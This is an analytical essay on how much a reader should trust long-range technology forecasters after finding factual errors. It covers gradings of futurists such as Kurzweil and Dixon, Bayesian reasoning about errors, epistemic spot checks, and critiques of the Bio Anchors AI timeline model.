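Dixon made a premise error. He knew roughly how fast computers were improving in 1998 but not why, and his forecast depended on the cause continuing. An engineer's knowledge would not have produced an exact figure for 2018 either. It would have helped mainly by giving him a reason to doubt the trend. Luu thinks a well-informed forecaster in 2000 would have put a lot of probability on much slower growth, and some on various inventions that might prevent the slowdown.

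This also helps explain why Kahn and Wiener did so well on computing while later futurists did badly. The trend in computing held between 1967 and 2000, so a forecaster could succeed by extending it without knowing how a transistor works. The later futurists extended it just before it changed.

Knowing that a trend will meet a limit isn't enough to forecast it accurately. Kaku, a theoretical physicist who said he had interviewed more than 150 scientists, expected trouble for silicon but didn't know enough about making chips to predict how it would unfold. He thought chipmakers would need X-rays or electron beams to print features smaller than 100 nanometres, but they went far below that size with ultraviolet light. He also expected progress to continue smoothly until about 2020 and then stop unless engineers replaced silicon. Progress slowed much earlier than that and didn't stop.

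### Right for the wrong reasons

Dixon's correct prediction about online backups rested on a mistake about disks, and Luu found similar mistakes behind several of Dixon's other correct predictions. For example, Dixon said that software would always have bugs, which has been true so far, but he thought this was because programmers would have to abandon their old code and write new code for each generation of chips. Luu, who has worked on software, says almost no bugs arise this way.

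Dixon also predicted flat-rate calls to anywhere in the world, reasoning that calls would become so cheap that measuring them would cost more than carrying them. Calls did become cheap, but records of who called whom take very little storage, and phone companies still keep them.

Luu counts both predictions as correct, and without such cases Dixon would score even less than 10%. They should count if the score is only meant to show how often Dixon was right, but a reader deciding whether to trust his next book should give them less weight, because he will probably use the same faulty reasoning again. For example, someone who believes that new chips cause most bugs would expect software to become reliable as soon as chips stop changing.

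Dixon also drew some wrong conclusions from correct facts. He knew that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that most homes in rich countries would have several by 2005. Yet he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, and their spread removed most of the reason for having more lines.

### How the grading rule changes the verdict

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reached a more favorable verdict on a different group of futurists. He asked Arb Research, Leech and Yagudin's firm, to score predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their stories, so nobody had picked them for the accuracy of their forecasts. Arb Research searched 475 files, covering about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and graded hundreds of predictions.

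Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, considers only predictions made at least 30 years ahead. He calculates accuracy by dividing correct predictions by the total of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses. The table also shows accuracy when these omitted cases are treated as wrong. A prediction counts as difficult if it went beyond existing trends, was oddly detailed or had no trend to follow.

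| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rule | Ambiguous and near misses count as wrong | Difficult predictions, Karnofsky's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover. Clarke predicted robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Karnofsky calls the three writers mediocre as a group but not hopeless, especially since they seem to have put little effort into their predictions.

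Luu objects to Arb Research's grading, which found that 30% to 45% of the three novelists' casual predictions came true. If that range is right, Luu's futurists look unusually bad, and deep knowledge looks less necessary. But some passages that Arb Research marked as correct say only that something "may well" happen, and one is only a question about whether computers would make sport less interesting. Luu would not have scored these at all. Others predict that an existing trend will become a little more noticeable. Luu did not regrade the whole set, so we don't know how far the novelists' scores would fall. Most of their predictions also had no date, and Arb Research generally assigned each undated prediction the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones.

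Kurzweil's record shows most clearly how much the scoring rule matters. Volunteers graded each prediction he made in 1999 about 2009 and 2019 as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Luu and Karnofsky interpreted the results very differently.

| Predictions | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 147 made since the 1990s, graded by Kurzweil | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
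| For 2009, graded by volunteers | True or weakly true, leaving out undecided | About 50% |
| For 2019, graded by volunteers | True or weakly true, leaving out undecided | A little over 25% |
| For 2019, graded by volunteers | Share of all votes that were "true" | 12% |
| For 2019, graded by volunteers | Average vote rounds to "true" | 3% |
| 59 from a list on Wikipedia, graded by Luu | True exactly as written | 7% |

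Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine, based on the volunteers' grades. Luu replies that the 12% figure is meaningless because the volunteers chose which questions to skip and some predictions received more votes than others. Luu prefers to average the votes on each prediction, which gives a "true" rating to only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019.

Luu's criticism of the 12% figure is sound, but the 3% figure is harsh. If four volunteers vote "true" and one votes "false", the average rounds to "weakly true", and the prediction counts as a failure. Averaging also makes a "false" rating hard to get, and only 32 predictions got one. The remaining 70 were rated between "true" and "false". The volunteers' results are also noisy. For 2009, eight people gave 506 ratings for 172 predictions, and only one person rated them all.

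Luu's 7% depends on reading every word literally. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked this as wrong because only the book-sized ones existed. Marking a prediction wrong when any part fails penalizes detailed predictions. If a prediction has four independent parts, each with a 60% chance of coming true, all four will come true only about 13% of the time. An author who made many such predictions would score about 13% under Luu's rule and about 60% with the kind of partial credit that Kott and Perconti allowed.

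A forecast's score also depends on how strictly its deadline is applied. Luu marked as wrong a prediction that computers would be making their own art and music in every field of the arts by 2019. AI systems that make pictures and music became widespread a few years later. The prediction was made 20 years ahead, so the rule Fye and colleagues used would have allowed any date up to 2025, and the prediction would probably have passed.

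Lenient grading can reward an author for saying very little. Kurzweil's successes on Luu's list include the predictions that the world economy would not collapse and that many deaf people would have cochlear implants, which were already spreading in 1999. These were nearly certain to come true and don't support his theory of accelerating change. Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticised Tetlock's choice of questions, won all 23 of his settled bets in Luu's review, mostly by betting against people with wild expectations. That record shows good judgment about which bets to accept, but betting this way could not have helped him foresee a large change before it was likely.

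These differences make it pointless to compare Luu's 10% with Karnofsky's 45% or Kott and Perconti's 76%. Comparing Yegge with the futurists is more reasonable, because Luu graded both by the same literal rule. Luu would raise Yegge's score to seven or eight out of nine on a looser rule that gives credit for the right direction. The Microsoft memos received only the looser kind of grading. Luu says the futurists' overall visions were also poor, but doesn't put a number on them.

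### Does knowledge explain the difference?

Even if the grading is fair, Luu's comparison has several weaknesses as evidence that knowledge improves long-range forecasts. The most serious is that Luu took the futurists from a list but picked the accurate forecasters from memory, and people remember successes. If a hundred programmers each made nine predictions with a 10% chance of coming true, about one of them would get at least four right by luck, and readers would remember that one. Luu acknowledges this and replies that Yegge kept making good predictions after Luu first noticed him. Yegge was also often right for the reasons he gave, which is less likely to happen by luck. The reply helps, but Luu didn't search for all of Yegge's later predictions.

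Luu also judged how well each author understood a subject after learning how the predictions turned out, and reasoning that led to a failed prediction can easily look shallow in hindsight. Hindsight bias is a small concern for computer chips, because textbooks and industry plans from the 1990s can confirm what engineers knew. It is also a small concern for life expectancy, because anyone could have looked up the figures in 2001 and found that Kurzweil had overstated their growth. It is a bigger concern for the general impression that the futurists' understanding was at "buzzword level", which no second reader has tested.

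Yegge also mostly looked five to ten years ahead, while many of the futurists' predictions were for ten to twenty years ahead or more. Luu answers that the futurists did badly at short range too. In 1998, for instance, Dixon expected rubbish bins that reordered food by 2000 and paper-thin display sheets by 2005. The difference in horizon therefore can't explain the whole gap. But Yegge is Luu's best-scored example of an informed forecaster, and his record is mostly evidence about forecasts too short to be long-range.

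Well-informed people often got things wrong. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, said there was no chance that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. According to Luu, Ballmer and his colleagues had information as good as that of Microsoft's leaders a decade earlier. Luu also says a competitor had the same information as Google about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, but misjudged it for years. Companies such as IBM, Sun and Novell surely employed many people who understood computers thoroughly, yet Luu thinks their leaders predicted the future much less accurately than Microsoft's did.

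Luu says only that knowledge makes good forecasts possible, and these cases don't refute that. But they make it hard to estimate how much knowledge helps. We would need to know how many well-informed people made bad forecasts, and Luu's method of choosing examples leaves out most of those people.

The futurists had two handicaps besides ignorance. They relied on a few big ideas, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did, and they wrote for a public that buys exciting books. Among Tetlock's hedgehogs, specialists did worse than people outside their field, so knowing more about chip design might only have given Kurzweil more arguments for acceleration. Yegge and the Microsoft executives differed from the futurists in all these ways. They also saw private company data, and Microsoft had some power to make its own predictions come true.

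These objections weaken the computing example less than the rest of the comparison. Engineers knew a fact that had to be false for the futurists' argument to work, and the forecasts failed in the way that fact implied. This is good evidence that a false premise about a mechanism can ruin a forecast, but it is no evidence that authors who make harmless factual slips also forecast badly.

### A blind test

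A better test would start with a list that nobody had chosen for accuracy, such as every book and trade-magazine article from 1995 to 2005 that made technology predictions with specific dates. It would include work by engineers, executives and journalists as well as futurists. Ballmer's remark about the iPhone would then count the same as Gates's memo about the internet.

Researchers would separate each author's statements about the present from the predictions and remove the names. Fact-checkers would see only the statements about the present and check them against sources published before the prediction. Different people would see only the predictions and grade them by rules the researchers had registered in advance, including one strict rule and one that allowed partial credit. If the conclusion about whether technical accuracy predicts forecasting accuracy changed with the rule, it would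 not be reliable.

A third group would read each argument, without being told which claims were wrong, and decide which factual claims the conclusion depended on. This would sort the mistakes into premise errors and surface errors without letting the outcome influence the choice.

To allow for easy questions, the researchers would compare each prediction with a simple extension of the trend, based only on data available to its author. They would also compare authors within the same field and at similar horizons, since a forecast about computers in 1970 was easier to get right than one about medicine. They would then check whether authors who made more mistakes about the present also made worse predictions.

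The test would need about 85 authors to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 190 for a correlation of 0.2. Each author would also need enough predictions for luck to average out. The Tauri and Arb Research collections could supply some of the predictions, but someone would have to go back to the original documents to check the authors' facts.

To find out whether learning more facts improves forecasts, researchers would have to give a technical briefing to a random half of a group of forecasters and compare the two halves' results. But a reader judging an author doesn't need to know the cause. If surface errors predicted bad forecasts almost as well as premise errors did, the engineer would be right to worry about an error in the battery company's name as well as one in the rate at which prices fall.

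## How much weight a factual mistake should carry

Nobody has run that blind test, so the engineer has to judge the author without knowing how often good forecasters get company names wrong. Probability theory can still show how that judgment should depend on such error rates. The numbers here are illustrative guesses.

A sound author is one whose knowledge and methods make their long-range forecasts right more often than other authors' forecasts. Suppose that 30% of the people who publish confident thirty-year forecasts are sound. Suppose also that 40% of sound authors and 70% of unsound ones would make a surface error, such as a wrong company name, in the few pages that the engineer checks. Out of 1,000 authors, 300 are sound and 120 of them make such an error, while 700 are unsound and 490 of them do. The engineer's author is one of the 610 who made an error, of whom 120 are sound, so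 the chance that this author is sound has fallen from 30% to about 20%.

A quicker route to the same answer uses the likelihood ratio. This is how probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The rule is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The author starts with odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The likelihood ratio for a slip is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, so the new odds are 0.43 × 0.57, or about 0.245. That is a probability of 0.245/1.245, or about 20%.

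Premise errors should be rarer among sound authors, because people who understand a subject usually check the facts their argument depends on. Suppose 5% of sound authors and 40% of unsound ones make such an error.

| What the engineer finds | Sound authors | Unsound authors | Likelihood ratio | Chance the author is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing checked yet | | | | 30% |
| No slip | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 46% |
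| One slip | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 20% |
| A premise error | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 5% |

An engineer who would think less of an author for a slip therefore has to think more of one who makes none.

The effect of a slip depends heavily on the guesses. If 60% of sound authors make such slips, one slip lowers the chance that an author is sound only to 27%. If 20% do, the chance falls to 11%. Much of the disagreement over how much factual mistakes matter is about how often good thinkers make them.

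### From the author to the forecast

The engineer cares about houses in 2056 more than about the author, so the calculation needs a second step. Suppose that sound authors are right on a long-range question like this one 60% of the time, and unsound authors 50%. Before the engineer checks anything, the chance that the forecast is right is

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53%

The chance that the forecast is right falls to about 52% after one slip and about 50.5% after a premise error. The changes are small because sound authors are right only ten percentage points more often than unsound ones. Even proof that the author was unsound would lower the chance only to 50%.

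The changes would be larger where skill makes more difference. On a short-range question that sound authors get right 80% of the time and unsound authors 50%, a slip would lower the chance that an author is right from 59% to 56%, and a premise error would lower it to 52%. The proportional loss can also be larger for a forecast of something unlikely. If sound authors are right about such forecasts 30% of the time and unsound authors 10%, the chance starts at 16% and falls to 14% after a slip or 11% after a premise error.

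A factual mistake can be a fair reason to choose a different author next time without being a good reason to change one's mind about what 2056 will be like.

### When the argument depends on the mistake

The 50.5% figure reflects only what we can infer about a forecaster from an error in a premise. The error also removes a reason to believe the forecast, however good the forecaster is.

Suppose the solar forecast has a 53% chance of being right if battery prices fall as fast as the author claims, but 20% if they fall half as fast. Correcting the rate then lowers the forecast's probability by 33 percentage points, whereas distrust of the author lowered it by only 2.5 points.

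It makes sense to correct the premise before judging the author. Once the engineer has corrected the rate, the author's reliability matters only for the parts of the argument the engineer can't check, such as a judgment about future electricity tariffs. Marking down the battery argument again because its author got the rate wrong would count the same mistake twice.

A conclusion can still be true when one of its premises is false, as Dixon's correct prediction about online backups shows. The 20% in this example is the chance that the conclusion is true for other reasons.

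A surface error can still suggest that premises the reader can't check are wrong. At the rates assumed above, the chance that an unchecked premise is wrong rises from about 30% to 33% once the engineer finds a surface error. This assumes that the two kinds of error are linked only by how sound the author is. The increase would be larger if careless authors took both kinds of fact from the same bad source. Errors in today's level and in the growth rate may be linked in the same way.

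### How the mistake came to light

The likelihood ratio also depends on how thoroughly someone checked for mistakes. Suppose sound authors get 1% of their checkable claims wrong, unsound authors get 3% wrong, and the errors are independent.

| Claims checked | Sound authors with an error | Unsound authors with an error | Chance of being sound if the check finds an error | Chance of being sound if it finds none |
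|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 13% | 34% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 18% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | 22% | 77% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99% | 29% | over 99% |

A critic who checks 300 claims in a book will almost certainly find a mistake, whoever wrote it, so learning only that a long book contains an error should hardly change anyone's opinion of it. The number of errors is much more informative if the reader also knows how many claims the critic checked. One error in ten claims lowers the chance that the author is sound to about 15%, while exactly three errors in 300 raise it to about 87%. If the critic lists the three errors but not the number of claims checked, readers can't tell that the result favors the author.

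The last column of the table is too optimistic, because real errors aren't independent. Two independent slips would lower the chance that the author is sound from 30% to about 12%. If both came from the same outdated table, the second would add almost no evidence, and the chance would stay near 20%. Similarly, a run of correct facts from one good encyclopaedia is weaker evidence than the same number from separate sources.

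Selective quotation weakens the evidence further. A hostile critic can drop a qualification, or quote a rough figure as if the author had meant it exactly. Suppose the critic can produce an apparent mistake this way for 90% of sound authors and 97% of unsound ones. A reader who sees the critic's example should then lower the chance that the author is sound only from 30% to about 28%.

Even a fair-minded checker can mistake a correct claim for an error. In *Epistemic legibility* (2022), Van Nostrand describes checking *Against the Grain*, James C. Scott's book on the earliest states. She looked up the first walled city and found a date 3,000 years earlier than Scott's date for the first "walled, territorial state". Scott was dating states, not walls, so the two dates did not conflict, but the gap would have looked like a serious mistake in a list of errors.

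Searching for errors also penalizes clear writers most. Van Nostrand calls a text legible if a reader can easily tell which claims its conclusions rest on and how to check them, whether or not the claims are true. She says people tend to argue with legible writing and leave vague writing alone. At the error rates above, a sound author who makes 100 checkable claims has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, while an unsound author who makes only five has a 14% chance. Counting mistakes without counting claims would therefore favor the unsound author.

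### Arguments for giving mistakes heavy weight

In *Why Speculate?*, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) complained that readers forgive mistakes far too easily. He described reading a newspaper article on a subject one knows well, which for him was show business. The journalist has understood nothing and may even have reversed cause and effect, as if wet streets caused rain. The exasperated reader then turns to the foreign news, forgets those errors and trusts what it says. Crichton called this the "Murray Gell-Mann Amnesia effect" because he had once discussed it with Gell-Mann, a physicist.

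There is a good argument for the complaint. Readers can often check only a newspaper's coverage of their own field, so that coverage is their best available sample of the rest, and neither the newspaper nor a hostile critic chose it. The argument is even stronger for a book by one author, because the person who got the batteries wrong also wrote the chapter on tariffs, whereas different journalists write different pages of a newspaper.

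The sample may still be unrepresentative. A newspaper could cover physics badly and elections well, and an expert notices small errors that would mislead nobody. Crichton's example is also severe. Reversing cause and effect is a mistake about the mechanism, and most stories that make this mistake depend on it. His complaint gives much less reason to reject an author for getting a company's name wrong.

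Crichton himself went much further. Dan Geer (2015), a computer-security specialist, summarizes the speech as a claim that nobody knows the future and that people who pretend to are self-serving or deluded. mherdeg, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, points out that Crichton dismissed experts' forecasts about the 2002 US steel tariffs. Later research found that the tariffs did harm output and employment, as some of those experts had expected. Crichton's description of newspaper readers' amnesia doesn't depend on his views about steel, so this error isn't a reason to distrust it. A strict follower of Crichton would have to distrust it anyway, along with the rest of the speech.

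The idea is also convenient for anyone who wants to ignore criticism. Carr (2024), in *Why Tech Billionaires Love the Author of Jurassic Park*, reports that technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Vinod Khosla, along with others, use it to dismiss sceptics. Almost every source makes some mistakes, so a reader who rejects sources for a single mistake can reject whichever ones they already dislike.

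English courts in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had a formal rule of this kind, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). If a witness had lied about one matter, the court had to presume that the witness was unreliable.

Jurors, like readers of a forecast, can't check most of what they hear, and a witness who lies under oath has shown that they are willing to deceive and could have done so anywhere in their testimony. Deliberate lies probably also distinguish good sources from bad ones better than careless slips do. Suppose an author has a 30% chance of being sound, and that 1% of sound authors and 10% of unsound authors invent a fact. Discovering one invention then lowers the chance that the author is sound to about 4%.

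This defence of the maxim applies only to lies. The author who named the wrong battery company probably misremembered, and the maxim gives no reason to treat that mistake as harshly as a fabrication.

American judges have since weakened the rule even for lies. In *Shecil v. United States* (1915), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit followed the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore in holding that the maxim concerns only the weight of testimony, not whether jurors may hear it. The court considered any instruction to jurors about credibility advisory at best, because judging credibility is their job. Jurors who believe that a witness knowingly lied no longer have to reject everything else the witness said. This is close to the likelihood-ratio approach, in which a lie counts against the rest of the testimony by an amount that depends on the case.

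A lie about one thing also reveals less about other things than people expect. Marquette University Law School describes a 2009 appeal involving a drug defendant who was carrying $765 when police arrested him. He said the money came from selling his minivan. The sentencing judge didn't believe him, concluded that he must have earned it by selling crack, and increased the drug quantity used to calculate his sentence. The Seventh Circuit held that the judge had reached that conclusion too quickly. A false explanation suggests that the truth was worse, but doesn't show what the truth was. Similarly, an author's false claim about batteries doesn't show how houses will get their power in 2056.

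### What spot checks can catch

Van Nostrand's spot checks are a method based on the heavy-weight view. Yoav Ravid writes in *Epistemic Spot Check* that many mistakes in a book's first pages suggest many more later, while few or none count slightly in the author's favor. A clean result also counted in the author's favor in the calculation above.

The method's main advantage is that readers choose which claims to check before knowing which are wrong. This removes most of the bias introduced by critics who report only failures. The method also serves its original purpose of saving readers from spending weeks on obviously bad books.

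Spot-checking takes considerable work, however. According to Aceso Under Glass, a spot check took perhaps half as much work as reading the section it covered, and thoroughly checking one paragraph of a published paper took Van Nostrand 10 to 20 hours. The table of error rates shows that a reader who checks ten claims has only a modest chance of catching an unsound author.

Van Nostrand later became dissatisfied with the method for other reasons. In *How's that Epistemic Spot Check Project Coming?* (2019), she writes that it worked well enough for catching obvious flaws, but pushed her towards either trusting a book or not. It also favored claims that were easy to prove over claims that mattered, and handled "severely flawed but deeply insightful" books badly. She began looking for what she calls load-bearing facts, the ones an author's conclusion depends on, and a mistake about one of these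 is a premise error.

Two of the books she was reading at the time show the difficulty. Beryl Rawson's *Children and Childhood in Roman Italy* seemed to her to present facts, such as an eleven-year-old's success in a poetry competition, without a thesis. A reader could verify them all and have nothing to conclude from them. A spot check also can't catch an author who makes few checkable claims. David Landes's *The Unbound Prometheus* made large claims about why Britain industrialised, but the parts she read offered no support for them. When she tried to check one, she found that scholars disagreed even about whether Britain's patent protection had been strong or weak.

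Kyle Harper's book on Rome passed her spot check almost flawlessly but did less well when she examined its argument. Harper used traces of the ancient climate to argue that good farming weather helped Rome flourish and that the end of that weather contributed to its collapse. After looking into the techniques for studying these traces, she judged that they left more uncertainty than the book admitted. This problem with a premise weakened the book's claims about causes, and her checks of individual facts had missed it.

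*Against the Grain* had flaws of both kinds. One of its dates for early humans was outdated, but only because a major reinterpretation had come out in the same year as the book, and Van Nostrand didn't hold it against Scott. She was much more bothered by a flaw that a fact-checker wouldn't have marked as an error. The book was about the earliest states but reached its halfway point before defining "state", so readers couldn't tell which archaeological evidence would count for or against its thesis.

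Correct facts can even make unsound claims look reliable. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that begin with exact, well-sourced numbers about neurons and then move on to vague promises about wellness. If unsound authors learn that readers check facts, they can hire a fact-checker and avoid mistakes as often as sound authors do. The likelihood ratio for a text without mistakes would then be 1, so the absence of mistakes would not help a reader judge whether its author is sound.

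*Cassette Tape Thoughts* describes a shift, after three and a half years of checks, from asking whether a book is good to investigating its "gears". This means finding out how the parts of the book's explanation fit together and whether each part matches reality. It is a better test of a long-range forecast than looking up names and dates, but the reader needs to know much more to do it.

Spot checks may still predict quality. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How’s that Epistemic Spot Check Project Coming?* suggested doing one check on each of many books to find out what predicts reliability. That would begin to replace the guessed error rates with measured ones, but nobody seems to have done it.

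### Arguments for giving mistakes light weight

In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), Scott Alexander argues for forgiving thinkers' mistakes. He imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis whenever someone presses a button. Half the hypotheses are false, and half are true and as important as relativity. He thinks the box would be the most valuable object in the world, and would still be wonderful if only one hypothesis in a thousand were true, because scientists could test them all.

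Alexander thinks original thinkers resemble the box. Isaac Newton spent years looking for codes in the Bible, and the chemist Linus Pauling thought vitamin C cured everything. Alexander argues that these failures come from the same habits as the successes. Someone unusually quick to see patterns will find some that nobody else has noticed and others that don't exist. If he is right, serious mistakes may be nearly as common among brilliant people as among cranks, which would put the likelihood ratio close to 1. Readers should then judge a thinker by the best idea, since they can ignore the bad ones.

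Readers can keep a thinker's good ideas and ignore the bad ones only if they can tell which ones are bad. Suppose that one idea in a hundred is worth $1,000 and the rest are worth nothing. If a test costs $1, each idea brings an average profit of $9. If no test exists and acting on an idea costs $50, each one brings an average loss of $40. Physicists could keep Newton's gravity and ignore his Bible codes because they could test gravity. People have to act on a forecast about 2056 before they can test it.

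Alexander accepts part of this. He says that an idea that looks good is more likely to have a hidden flaw if it comes from someone with 99 stupid ones, and that readers who can't recognise errors should choose a source with a conventional, reliable record. His argument is strongest for a reader who wants new possibilities to consider. An author who gets battery prices wrong may still be the first to mention that households could share batteries through a local network, and the engineer can look into that idea separately.

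The best-known reply came from a reader who had often used Alexander's argument and came to regret it. She wrote that communities need to know whose claims they can build on without rechecking everything, and that ridiculing plainly bad reasoning helps them find out. She added that even someone who only wants ideas can fall for a manipulative writer and lose a lot of time. She still didn't think honest mistakes were a reason to stop listening to anyone. Alexander mostly agreed. He said he had been thinking of books, and that people are worse at filtering out bad ideas when they meet a charismatic person face to face.

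Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), he compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent who makes an equally surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives a reason, it is sensible to believe the geologist. But if both make equally good technical cases, and a reader who understands them confirms the references, the geologist has little advantage left.

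The reason is that expertise is only indirect evidence. A true claim tends to have good arguments for it, and experts tend to believe it because they have seen those arguments. A reader who has seen the arguments too has little more to learn from the experts' belief:

P(true, given the argument and the expert's opinion) = P(true, given the argument)

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. If the sprinkler is on, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. If all we know is that it is night, the chance is 9%. But if we already know that the sprinkler is on, learning that it is night doesn't change the 90% chance.

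A factual slip, like a bad credential, gives readers a reason to doubt an argument they haven't checked. If the engineer has verified every step of the battery argument, the author's mistake about the largest company is irrelevant. This is the best argument for ignoring surface errors, and it also explains why the same reader should take errors in the premises seriously, since the premises are part of the argument.

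Yudkowsky admitted that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. An expert is more likely to know about evidence against a claim, and a reader can't detect an omission just by checking what the author included. Some steps in an argument also depend on judgment that takes decades to acquire. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that complete technical cases are rare, and that people often publish only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky gave global warming as an exception to his advice, because the evidence is so extensive that an amateur who tries to check it will do worse than one who tries to choose a trustworthy authority.

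Readers usually can't check every part of a long-range forecast. The engineer can check today's battery prices and perhaps the physics of batteries, but can't confirm that prices will keep falling for thirty years or that governments will let households leave the grid. For those claims the engineer depends on the author's judgment, so evidence about the author still matters. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports ignoring surface errors only in the parts of a forecast that a reader can fully check.

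### Questions to ask about a mistake

Yudkowsky has also argued that critics should show that an idea is wrong before explaining what flaw in someone's thinking produced it. Under Zack Davis's *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism* (2023), commenters disagreed about whether a writer must present things in that order. One suggested that the order matters most in the critic's own thinking, where judging the idea should come before judging the person. For a mistake in a forecast, that means starting with the argument:

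1. Does the argument use it? If correcting the fact changes the conclusion, the forecast needs revising by that amount, however good the author is.

2. Which way does it push the conclusion? The author exaggerated the fall in prices, which made solar houses look more likely. If the author had understated it, correcting the mistake would have strengthened the forecast. The direction matters more when there are several mistakes. Five independent errors, each equally likely to help or hurt the author's case, would all help it only once in 32 times. A pattern like that suggests bias, and the engineer should suspect the unchecked figures of leaning the same way.

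3. Does it recur? One wrong price repeated in three chapters is still one mistake. Three wrong prices from three different sources suggest that the author doesn't check things. Either way, the engineer should compare the number of mistakes with the number of claims checked.

4. Did the author correct it? Suppose that 60% of sound authors and 20% of unsound ones correct a slip within a month of hearing about it. A correction would raise the chance that the author is sound from 20% to about 42%, which is higher than it was before the engineer found the slip. If no correction came, it would fall to about 11%. Correcting a company's name costs an author almost nothing, though. An author who corrects the rate of decline in battery prices should also revise the forecast for 2056, or explain why it doesn't need to change.

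## AI forecasts criticised for their technical details

Critics have examined the technical details of two well-known AI forecasts, and AI has changed enough since then to test some of their criticisms. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, commonly called "Bio Anchors", estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. "AI 2027", published in 2025, described how AI might overtake people by the end of 2027. We can't estimate how often such criticism is right from two famous forecasts picked with hindsight, but we can work out which of the disputed details affected the forecast date, and by how much.

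### How Bio Anchors works

According to Scott Alexander's post *Biological Anchors* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) based the estimate on how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI and how soon a developer could afford them.

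Cotra estimated the number needed using comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs, and another was the computation performed by all animal brains in evolutionary history. She weighted the anchors and combined them. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, an early critique, counts six anchors and points out that the combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

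She then projected how quickly the available computation would grow. Companies spend more each year, a dollar buys more operations, and better training methods get more out of each operation. Multiplying these yearly growth factors together gives the growth in effective computation. If that growth is steady,

years to wait = log(computation needed / computation available now) / log(yearly growth factor)

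GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If a transformative AI needed the equivalent of 10³³ and effective computation grew 3.6-fold a year, reaching that level would take 18 years. A tenfold error in the requirement would change that by less than two years, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would cut it to about ten years.

In her best-guess version, Cotra estimated about a 46% chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2050. Her own median was also 2050, which she brought forward to 2040 in August 2022.

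### The objection about computer prices

By 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist and Luu had both objected that this elaborate model depended mainly on one or two numbers. Luu singled out the forecast of how many operations a dollar would buy, and argued that Cotra had no good basis for it because she was not an expert in semiconductors or computer architecture.

The model's results varied with that number. Its estimated probability of transformative AI by 2100 was 34% if computers never got cheaper, 52% if a dollar eventually bought 864 times as much computation, 78% under Cotra's own projection, and 88% if computation were free.

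A defender of the model, who disclosed a family connection to Cotra, replied that her projection was for an improvement of nearly nine million times, so a rise from 34% to 78% was not surprising. The defender added that it mattered little for forecasts of the next ten or twenty years. The defender also pointed out that Luu had called the model's output nonsense partly because only a sixfold improvement raised the chance from 34% to 52%, when the improvement was actually 864-fold. Luu corrected the mistake, which removed that argument but not the complaint about expertise.

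Luu criticised a premise of Cotra's forecast, since its date depends on computer prices. But Luu objected to how Cotra had reached her number, and someone without expertise can still make a good estimate.

### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) reviews the inputs using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox graded Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model by comparing its inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections for the next few years. Most of the criticisms also apply to Cotra's version.

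| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3. On a log scale, the efficiency of training methods accounts for about three quarters of the error. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, the input that Luu had criticised. But they left out the growing length of training runs, which made their figure for physical computation too low.

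So correcting the price of computation would hardly have changed the forecast date, at least on the evidence from 2020 to 2025. Luu's objection became less important because the likely date moved much closer, but this doesn't refute it, since five years of good results don't establish whether prices will keep falling until 2100.

Cotra herself had flagged the input that made her forecast inaccurate, the efficiency of training methods. She wrote that she had done very little research on it and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Nostalgebraist quoted this remark, but only as a secondary point.

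Cotra's main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on a narrow, well-defined task, so she used a lower rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement, whereas progress on the most advanced AI was much faster.

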